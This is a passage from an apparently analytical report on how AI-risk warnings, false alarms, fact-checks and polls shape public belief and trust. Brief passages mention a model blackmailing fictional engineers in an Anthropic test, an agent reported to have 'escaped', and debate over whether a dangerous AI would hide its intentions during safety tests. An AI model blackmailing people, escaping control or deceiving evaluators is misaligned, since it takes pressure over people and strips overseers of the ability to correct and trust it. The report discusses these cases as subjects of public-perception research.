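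Most of these messages recommend an action that protects the person who takes it, such as getting a vaccine. AI warnings differ because no reader can prevent human extinction by changing their own habits. The closest equivalent is a political action, such as signing a petition for regulation. If the health results carry over, a warning about AI should work better when it explains why the proposed law or treaty would reduce the danger. Telling readers that signing is easy should add little. But informed people disagree about which AI policies would work, whereas doctors know that the tetanus vaccine does. A campaigner who promises that a treaty will prevent catastrophe may gain support by presenting another disputed judgement as fact.

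### Descriptions that make AI sound human

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how language that treats AI as a person affects readers, which content analyses can't show by counting such language. The participants were 815 Americans recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026.

Of these participants, 718 read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles, either about large language models or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy or watch. The researchers had edited each set into two versions with the same substance. In the human-like version, participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the plain version that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and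 after reading, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including views on losing control of AI, on whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, and on who is to blame when AI causes harm. They compared human-like and plain wording using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no difference for 12 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other, how well AI would perform compared with human teachers. They also cite two earlier studies in which human-like wording made no overall difference to people's judgements of AI products.

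Nguyen and colleagues worry that words such as "rogue" shield OpenAI's managers from blame. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, describing a technology in human terms did not lead people to hold its developers less responsible, but the texts were neutral explanations of how the technology works. A news report that an agent "escaped" may influence readers more, because it describes a specific event for which someone might be to blame.

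The other 97 participants read unedited excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, one of which said that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor of about 37). Their views on whether AI would replace human workers stayed much the same, and the evidence on fear of losing control was inconclusive.

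These results come from comparing answers before and after reading, as at the Harvard event, without a control group. This is a particular problem for the result on safety testing, because the researchers asked different questions on that subject before and after, which could explain some of the change. The comparison between human-like and plain wording doesn't have this problem, because both groups answered the same questions.

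People who read about catastrophe also used more human-like language when they later described a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but its Bayes factor is 2.7, and they call the evidence for another result weak at 2.9. If the effect is real, alarming content may lead people to talk about AI as though it were a person, even if talking that way does little to alarm them. A single session can't show the effects of years of such language, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* leaves open whether it helps make speculative AI minds seem vivid.

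### Almost no tests of false claims

Nearly all these experiments vary the theme, emphasis or wording of warnings that are either true or open to dispute. Hoes and Gilardi measured participants' belief in conspiracies and in falsehoods unrelated to AI, but did not show anyone a false story about AI. Ward's experiment, which described a hypothetical nerve agent attack, comes closest to doing so, but it measured readers' concern, not whether they thought the attack had happened.

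King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 workers, some of whom took orders from an algorithm instead of a human manager. Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to their views on using AI in government decisions, whereas factual information about the technology could shift opinion significantly. A convincing falsehood might do the same, but measuring its effect would require questions with right answers. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) included questions about factual knowledge of AI and automation in a survey experiment on AI's economic effects, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. However, they studied political conflict over jobs rather than false reports.

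The story that Claude blackmailed its engineers would be a good test of how misinformation about AI risk affects beliefs. Researchers could show one group an accurate report of Anthropic's experiment, in which the engineers were fictional, show a second group a false version in which they were real, and show a control group nothing. They would then ask participants whether any real engineer had been threatened and how worried they were about AI. If the false version raised the share who believed in a real threat from 20% to 25%, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Hoes and Gilardi's last study had about 1,200 people in each group, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Ethics may be a bigger one, since researchers normally have to correct a falsehood before participants leave, which makes it hard to measure how long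 the false belief would have lasted.

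## Experiments on false alarms, corrections and trust

Most experiments on AI warnings test a single message, so they can't show whether a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning. Researchers have tested this with weather warnings but hardly at all with AI.

The closest work on AI is about the people who give warnings. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one study, 500 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences imagined warning the public about risks from AI. They worried more about criticism when the risk was severe but unlikely (average rating 3.56) than when it was moderate but likely (2.96).

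Their worry has some basis. In another of the studies, judges and lawyers thought a decision to warn was less justified if the danger did not occur, even though unlikely dangers usually don't. People who had described the danger as unlikely but worth addressing kept more trust than those who gave no likelihood. The cases were imaginary, and participants judged the person who had warned rather than deciding whether to heed a second warning.

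### Sixty nights of salting roads

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) analysed how 354 students responded to repeated warnings. Each student played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 nights. Every night they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

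Most students also received advice from a computer program. The researchers changed the number of false alarms by varying the chance of freezing at which the program advised salting. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. The table uses the fuller results in LeClerc's (2014) doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

| Program advised salting at | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Average trust (1–6) |
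|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of freezing | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 |

Compared with the 20% threshold, which gave the best advice, the 10% threshold produced nine more false alarms and lowered trust by 0.30 points, about a third of a standard deviation. Students also followed the advice less often and made worse decisions, at an expected cost of about $37 a night. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) quotes the researchers' conclusion that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

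Trust fell modestly, but the share of warnings that proved right also fell only slightly, from 36% to 32%. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' theorem, it fell from 47% to 18%. The students reacted to the extra false alarms, but the experiment can't show how people would treat a speaker who is almost always wrong.

Warning less often did not solve the problem. At the 40% threshold, the program missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. On average, its advice no longer influenced what students did, even though they rated their trust as highly as other students did. AI researchers who rarely warn in order to protect their reputations could lose influence in the same way if they miss a real danger.

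Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of freezing. They trusted the forecasts more than the other half did (2.74 against 2.49), followed the advice more often and saved about $50 a night. But there was no sign that seeing probabilities reduced the loss of trust from false alarms. When false alarms rose from 29 to 38, trust fell from 2.83 to 2.38 among students who saw probabilities, and from 2.42 to 2.29 among those who did not. With only about 40 students in each group, the difference between the two falls may be due to chance.

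In a similar laboratory game, recommendations alone worked better than probabilities alone when the right choice was to do nothing, but probabilities worked better when people needed to take precautions. An instruction to act without a probability implies certainty, so it loses more credibility when nothing happens. Forecasts that combined the two kept most of the benefits of both.

These results are a reason to state probabilities in warnings about AI. But estimates of extinction risk have no track record like that of weather forecasts, and listeners might trust them too much just because they are numbers.

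### False alarms about tornadoes

Records of real tornadoes suggest that false alarms can lead to deaths. In the United States from 1986 to 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries than expected, after adjusting for other factors. The pattern held when researchers measured false alarms over areas of different sizes and periods of different lengths.

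False alarms were not randomly assigned, so places with more of them may differ from the others in ways that the adjustment missed. Casualties are also an indirect measure of trust, because people may believe a warning and still ignore it, or may never hear it. Still, the tornado records show what happened to people in real danger, unlike a game with small cash prizes.

This research would be difficult to repeat with AI. Trainor and colleagues (2015) explain that the US National Weather Service tracks how many tornadoes it misses, how many of its warnings are false and how much notice it gives. Warnings about AI come from many speakers and often lack a date or place, and no agency scores them.

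Some false alarms are worth accepting when the danger is serious. The LessWrong post *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* calculates that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth accepting to prevent the loss. This holds only if people still respond to the hundredth alarm, and neither the game nor the tornado records come close to testing that.

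### Measures against misinformation

Efforts to fight falsehoods can also reduce trust in accurate information. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants either saw two mock Facebook posts containing one of six measures against misinformation or were in a control group. They then rated the accuracy of two invented claims and three true ones on a four-point scale.

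The table shows the changes among the 2,008 Americans, compared with the control group.

| Measure | Rated accuracy of false claims | Rated accuracy of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting bias | No clear change | −0.10 |
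| News about misinformation, noting that it is limited | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| News about misinformation, without that context | −0.14 | −0.13 |

The fact-checks were the only measures that made Americans better at telling true claims from false ones. The two fact-checks did not differ significantly. The one that stressed the claim rather than the speaker looks safer in this table, but in Poland it made people more sceptical of true statements.

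In Poland, only the fact-checks reduced belief in false information, while four of the six measures lowered belief in true claims. In Hong Kong, no measure had a significant effect, possibly because the participants were younger. The claim in the paper's abstract that "all interventions successfully reduce belief in false information" is therefore too broad.

Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small loss of belief in true claims may outweigh the benefit of reducing belief in false ones, because most people see far more accurate news than false news. The fact-check that stressed the speaker reduced belief in each false claim about three times as much as in each true one. If every point on the scale matters equally, it would therefore do more harm than good for a reader who sees more than about three true claims for every false one. A fact-check of a dangerous falsehood could still be worthwhile.

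Most of the measures also did not change people's trust in institutions such as journalism, science and government, and in the United States both the good and the bad effects had disappeared a week later. These results are evidence of temporary doubt about particular claims rather than a lasting collapse in trust. *Author Correction* (2024) added funding from Meta, Facebook's owner, to the study's declaration of interests. The paper had previously mentioned this funding only in the acknowledgements. Meta has an interest in research on measures that platforms might have to adopt, but other researchers can check the results because the data are public.

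A second experiment tested fact-checks and general warnings separately. In *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023) assigned 1,305 Americans to read a false or misleading article, the same article followed by a fact-check, a warning that misinformation was everywhere, a message explaining that misinformation is fairly rare, or an unrelated story about a painting. Everyone then rated how credible they found four accurate news items.

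People who had read the general warning or only the misleading article found the accurate news less credible than the control group did. People who had read both the misleading article and the fact-check did not differ significantly from the control group. People who had read that misinformation is rare did not find the news more credible than the control group did, but they rated it higher than people who had read the misleading article or the warning.

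People can fact-check a false story about AI by explaining, for example, that Claude did not blackmail a real engineer and describing what Anthropic tested. If they instead give a general warning that AI news is full of hype, readers may also doubt accurate reports, such as those about the attack on Hugging Face.

Labels on machine-written text, like those on the EA Forum, can also affect what readers believe. In an experiment with 3,861 people, participants rated a news article about a proposed policy as less accurate when it was labelled as AI-made, but the label did not change their support for the policy. Such labels may help readers if machine-written articles contain more errors, but they also make readers doubt the accurate ones.

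### Replies and later tests

Other psychologists think the side effects may be smaller than they look. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, accepts that any countermeasure may create some general scepticism. But it cites a meta-analysis in which inoculation, which prepares people for misinformation before they see it, made them better overall at telling true from false. It also suggests that some of the scepticism may come from study design, such as showing people more false items than true ones.

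That example does not explain the two experiments above. Hoes and colleagues used more true claims than false ones, and van der Meer and colleagues asked people to rate only accurate news. Van der Meer and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to rate credibility may itself make them suspicious, but every group in their experiment answered the same question.

*Striking the balance between fake and real*, a later test, found more mixed results. Media literacy messages had no overall effect on people's ability to tell true from false, but some reduced belief in misinformation or in accurate information, depending on how much participants already trusted the media. A general warning may therefore do the most harm among people who are already suspicious, though the researchers conclude only that messages may need to suit different levels of trust.

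*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports stronger effects from warnings about AI persuasion. In two experiments with 3,208 people, warnings reduced AI's effect on political attitudes and beliefs by 48%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. General warnings worked about as well as specific ones. But less persuasion does not by itself mean better judgement, because people may have resisted bad arguments or ignored good ones.

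### Baum's strategies against superintelligence misinformation

Baum's 2018 paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute proposes nine strategies, five to prevent misinformation about superintelligence and four to correct it. Baum prefers prevention because falsehoods can still influence people after a correction. In one kind of experiment, people who accepted that no volatile chemicals had been present at a fire still named the chemicals as its cause. He admits his ideas for prevention are more speculative, because researchers have mostly studied correction.

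Much depends on what Baum counts as misinformation. His clearest example is the psychologist Steven Pinker's statement in 2018 that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build AGI, when a survey had found 45. But Baum also applies the word to whichever side is wrong in debates that are still open, such as whether a dangerous AI would reveal itself during safety tests or hide its intentions until later. Nobody yet knows which side of these debates needs correcting.

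For clearly false claims, Baum's proposal to explain in detail what is wrong, what is right and why has the best support. *Just the Facts* (2026) reanalyses two earlier experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in one experiment and 13 in the other, compared with a control group. Baum also advises against just telling people that a claim is false, because repeating it might strengthen their belief. This advice looks too cautious, because the fact-checks that Hoes and colleagues tested weakened belief in false claims.

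Another of Baum's strategies is inoculation, which means telling people in advance which false claim they may hear, why it is wrong and perhaps why others spread it. This is promising if it addresses a particular falsehood, because it is then closer to an early fact-check than to the general warning that reduced belief in accurate news. Explaining why others spread the claim is riskier, because accusing a company or campaigner of lying requires separate evidence.

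Baum also wants people who spread falsehoods to suffer damage to their reputations. In a field experiment he cites, some American state legislators made fewer false statements after receiving letters about the damage they could suffer if fact-checkers caught them. That supports penalties for checkable falsehoods. Applying the same penalties to forecasts could silence honest people, since the AI researchers in Caviola and colleagues' study already feared criticism for warning about unlikely dangers.

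The trust experiments are little help in judging two strategies aimed at institutions. Baum suggests employees could press AI companies not to mislead the public, as Google's staff successfully opposed its work on Project Maven, a military AI project. That episode shows staff can change a company's policy, but it was not about misinformation. He also raises legal requirements but doubts they suit the subject. The American case against the tobacco companies took from 1999 to 2009, and the facts about AI could change completely in that time.

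Baum's advice on motives is fair in principle because he applies it to both sides. AI researchers may dismiss superintelligence to protect their field's reputation, while people who dream of building it may want to believe it is near. He recommends acknowledging what people value before presenting evidence they may not like, though none of the experiments above tests this on AI. He also recommends keeping AI out of party politics, which fits Kahan and colleagues' findings on Zika. Finally, he suggests using research funding and conference places to make it easier for scientists to say that superintelligence is possible, if that is correct. But rewarding one answer would make later agreement among scientists weaker evidence for it.

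### Where the comparison with climate change fails

Several of the strategies borrow from research on global warming, where campaigners can point to a strong scientific consensus. Baum cites studies in which telling people about that consensus increased their belief in climate science, including among people with political reasons to doubt it. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* found that articles giving climate sceptics equal weight made people underestimate how much scientists agree, although the effect was only just statistically significant and did not clearly extend to support for climate policy. Telling people about the consensus beforehand raised their estimates of it.

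AI researchers have no comparable agreement about extinction. In May 2023, many prominent ones signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and reported the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title's question by saying that the survey "suggests not". A campaigner who quoted only the statement or only the survey could give the public a false impression of consensus.

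Baum recognises this problem and wants experts to work towards agreement, starting with simple facts, such as that projects to build AGI exist. Agreement on that fact would correct Pinker's claim but would not show how dangerous the projects are. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, so even a real consensus on AI might carry less weight than the consensus on climate.

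Baum's plan to educate prominent voices relies on another climate comparison. He likens AI researchers who don't study superintelligence to television weather forecasters, who were often more sceptical about global warming than other earth scientists were. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers some support, because the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, but worried people may also be more likely to study it. Unlike established climate science, AI risk is still disputed, so a course on AI safety could teach one side as settled.

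Baum's remaining strategy is to steer journalists away from false debates and towards open questions, such as how governments should regulate AI. This makes sense where one side is plainly wrong, as with the claim that nobody was trying to build AGI. But whether AI could cause human extinction is an open question, so a newspaper that quoted only one side would misrepresent what experts think.

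## Surveys of belief and trust

A representative survey shows what a population believes, but unlike an experiment, it can't separate the effects of years of headlines, products and conversations. The results of surveys about AI risk also differ by far more than sampling error can explain, mostly because pollsters ask different questions.

### How many people expect AI to end humanity?

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, reports on an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults. In the survey, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to cause the end of humanity, and 63% thought it was likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

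A different 63% figure comes from a poll for Politico, in which Public First questioned 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation. Asked about the risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, 17% called that outcome almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* correctly reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but not all of them thought extinction was likely. Someone who accepted Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade could call that a moderate risk and still expect humanity to survive.

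Some coverage lost this distinction. The headline of Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) presents a judgement about risk as an emotion. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) has an accurate headline, but the line below it describes about two-thirds of respondents as warning of "moderate risk", although more people chose the two stronger answers than chose that one.

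Other pollsters got much lower or much higher figures. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which only 27% called extinction from AI likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When YouGov asked in March about technology of any kind, 41% were concerned that it would end the human race.

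| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

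The same person could give an alarming answer to one of these questions and a calm answer to another without contradicting themselves. Many people would worry about a 1% chance of extinction, so being concerned about an event doesn't require thinking it likely. Quinnipiac's question was also about what AI "could potentially" do, and a claim like that is much easier to accept than one about what AI will do.

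The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, because both questions were about likelihood. One survey covered all adults and the other registered voters, and some people may think AI could "destroy humanity" without killing everyone. Belief could also have fallen by half in eight months, but no other series shows a similar drop.

### People who agree with the question

Some people agree with almost anything a pollster suggests, a tendency called acquiescence bias. An earlier YouGov survey about nine possible causes of human extinction gives a rough idea of its size. In that survey, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. If everyone who gave that answer about aliens would have given it about any threat, they would make up more than half of the 44% who gave it about AI.

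That judgment is probably too harsh. Only one in ten people were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, and the likelihood ratings ranged from 25% for aliens to 70% for nuclear weapons, so most people were telling the threats apart. Agreement bias may add several points to the share of people who give an alarming answer, but it can't explain most of that share.

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. In a forum discussion of *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a commenter criticised YouGov for beginning a question with "How concerned, if at all". People who have never thought about extinction from AI might feel they ought to be at least somewhat concerned when a pollster asks about it.

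Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 53% said yes. In a Gallup (2026) poll with Bentley University, only 39% chose more harm than good, because 52% chose a middle option, equal amounts of each. Policy questions have the same problem. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was good enough and that development should pause, while 31% wanted to carry on. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

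### Did the September warnings change minds?

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by asking the same question more than once. According to Our World in Data, most surveys about AI offer only a snapshot, so comparable long-run data are rare. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and also found that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the surveys and experiments.

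SmarterArticles says that the September warnings "did move the numbers", but it cites only the Politico poll and gives no earlier result from the same question. Comparing Politico's 63% with YouGov's 53% from the year before would not show a change either, because people can see "at least a moderate risk" of something without thinking it "likely".

Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life is a better test. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm than good in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In late September the figure was 53%. If each poll has a margin of error of three points, the change from March to September has a margin of about four, so a rise of more than about two points is unlikely. The 11-point increase came before the warnings.

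Unlike Quinnipiac's results, YouGov's September headlines report rising concern about AI. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings. These results don't necessarily conflict with Quinnipiac's, because someone could become more worried about a distant catastrophe without expecting more trouble from AI in daily life than before.

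Polls on the speed of AI development also show no sign of a jump, though the comparison is between different pollsters. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) includes a Fox News poll of voters from January. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, and YouGov (2026) asked a similar question from 9 to 11 May. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll taken after the warnings, in which the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, questioned 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September.

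| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The Pew Research Center let people say they were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, a higher share than AP-NORC found after the warnings. Differences between pollsters could hide a modest rise, but a dramatic one should have been visible.

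### A widening gap between the parties

The warnings may have divided people more than they raised average concern. In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. When YouGov asked a similar question about three weeks later, the figures were 71% and 66%. In AP-NORC's September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said the same.

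Talking Points Memo saw little difference between the parties in the Politico poll, which took place as Trump was calling extinction fears a hoax. A few days later, in YouGov's poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This timing fits the theory that a position on AI risk is becoming a sign of party loyalty, but the difference between the polls could also come from the answers they measured. Democrats and Republicans could agree that AI poses "at least a moderate risk" and still disagree about whether the risk is "very serious".

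A longer comparison suggests that the split also has older causes. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Figures from these two years alone don't show when liberals became more worried. Liberals may also have different experience with AI. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 18% of very liberal Americans used it regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones.

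Pollsters finished all of these polls by the end of September, about three weeks after Coxon's post, so the polls can't show whether a change that month lasted. The best way to find out would be to use a panel, which surveys the same people again. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed one in February and March and again in June and July, keeping 93% of its earlier participants. Asking that panel the same questions again would show whether people had changed their minds, with far less noise than comparing two separate samples.

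### Whom people trust on AI

Few Americans trust AI companies. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 45% said they didn't trust the companies' leaders at all and 29% said "not so much", while only 3% trusted them a lot. Seven months earlier, 59% of adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. People may distrust executives more than companies, so the 15-point difference doesn't prove that trust fell after the warnings. In the Gallup survey, only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, Semafor reports.

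About half of the people in the Politico poll thought that the AI leaders who issue warnings believe what they say. The charge that extinction talk is a sales pitch has therefore not persuaded everyone, even though trust in these leaders is very low.

Trust in the government is no higher. Gottfried and colleagues report that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Over the same period, the presidency changed hands and Democrats replaced Republicans as the more sceptical group, so some of this distrust is probably about who is in power rather than about AI. In the Fox News polls, the share of voters with confidence in federal regulation of AI changed little, from 39% in 2023 to 36% in January 2026.

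In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their party was better equipped to handle AI. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's performance on AI.

Pollsters have asked much less about whether people trust scientists and journalists on AI. This gap matters because safety advocates fear that exaggeration will make people ignore sound warnings, and most such warnings come from researchers and reach the public through the news. The finding that Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists doesn't show whether trust in AI scientists has fallen.

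"Trust" is also a vague word. Biały and colleagues found that studies use it for anything from the reliability of a system to faith in the institution running it. A person might trust a hospital's diagnostic software and distrust the company that wrote it. Low trust can come from accurate information, so it isn't always a sign of a damaged discussion. For example, someone might lose confidence in OpenAI after learning that it ran risky tests without monitoring that it already used elsewhere.

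### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Two studies come closer to linking the media with attitudes. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022, and 1,488 others in July and August 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Participants rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, diagnose an illness or release a prisoner.

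Averaged across the seven decisions, the share who found this "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted only humans to decide, without any advice from AI, rose from 18% to 26%. Most people in both surveys still wanted humans and AI to work together.

Baumann and colleagues also searched 187 Swiss news outlets and found that the proportion of articles about AI had tripled. This makes news coverage a plausible cause, but their questionnaire didn't ask which news people read or watched, so they couldn't check whether heavy readers' views had changed more than other people's. They counted articles without assessing their quality. Accurate reports about biased hiring software could have reduced acceptance as much as exaggerated ones.

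Direct experience is another possible cause. By the second survey, 45% of participants had tried ChatGPT, and any who had seen it invent an answer had good reason not to want it used in medical decisions. Acceptance fell among people with less education but stayed fairly stable among those with university degrees.

The study provides almost no evidence about fear of extinction, because participants first read a definition of AI that excluded "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", with Skynet as an example. The definition kept their attention on existing software, which suited the study's purpose, but it also presented the disputed claim that superintelligence is unrealistic as settled. A few months earlier, many prominent researchers had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

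### Television news and election misinformation

In *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) report an August 2023 survey of 1,000 American adults. They found that 83.4% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could spread misinformation during the 2024 election campaign.

People who followed AI news more often were more likely to be concerned. Each step up a seven-point scale, from never to several times an hour, was associated with 28% higher odds of concern, after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Having used ChatGPT or a similar tool made no clear difference.

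The researchers then compared seven sources of AI news, and only television had a statistically significant link with concern. People who got AI news from television had 1.47 times the odds of being concerned, equivalent to roughly 86% being concerned, compared with 81% of those who did not. The estimate for print was nearly as large, at about 1.43, but less certain. Testing seven sources also creates about a 30% chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent. The evidence linking concern to AI news in general is therefore stronger than the evidence linking it to television in particular.

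Yan and colleagues write in a heading that AI news "contributes to rising concerns". A single survey can't show this, because it can't measure a rise and because worried people may follow more news. Age also makes the result harder to interpret, since the link between television and concern was especially strong among people aged 65 and over. The study did not examine what the programmes said, so it contains no evidence that their coverage was poor.

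The concern was also justified. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the primary. People who had learned from television that this could happen were better informed as a result.

Yan and colleagues recommend teaching people about AI in ways that build knowledge rather than fear. That may be worthwhile for other reasons, but familiarity with AI doesn't reliably make people less worried. In YouGov's survey of nine possible causes of extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late 2024 survey of 1,110 American adults in which 36% of all respondents had this concern, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great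 deal about AI.

### Jobs, electricity and real incidents

The best long series of surveys doesn't show the rise in concern that we would expect if a growing supply of poor material were making people afraid of AI. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Pew's latest survey covered 3,488 adults and ran from 22 to 28 June 2026.

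| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared and the first open letters made headlines. Concern then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years while machine-written text spread across the web. Over those years, concern kept rising among people under 30 but fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Widespread low-quality content would not obviously move these groups in opposite directions unless they saw very different material.

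Worry about jobs is a more obvious explanation for the young. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among all adults rose from 64% to 71%. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the Terminator films to Ortutay and Sanders but said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

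Electricity costs are another cause of public concern about AI. In a poll that RealClearPolling reported in February 2026, 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI grows and 24% named blackouts, while 21% named job losses. CBS News found that large majorities thought gaining more power and replacing human workers were top reasons AI companies encourage people to use AI. People who already believe this may distrust a company's statements about extinction even if they have never seen an exaggerated one.

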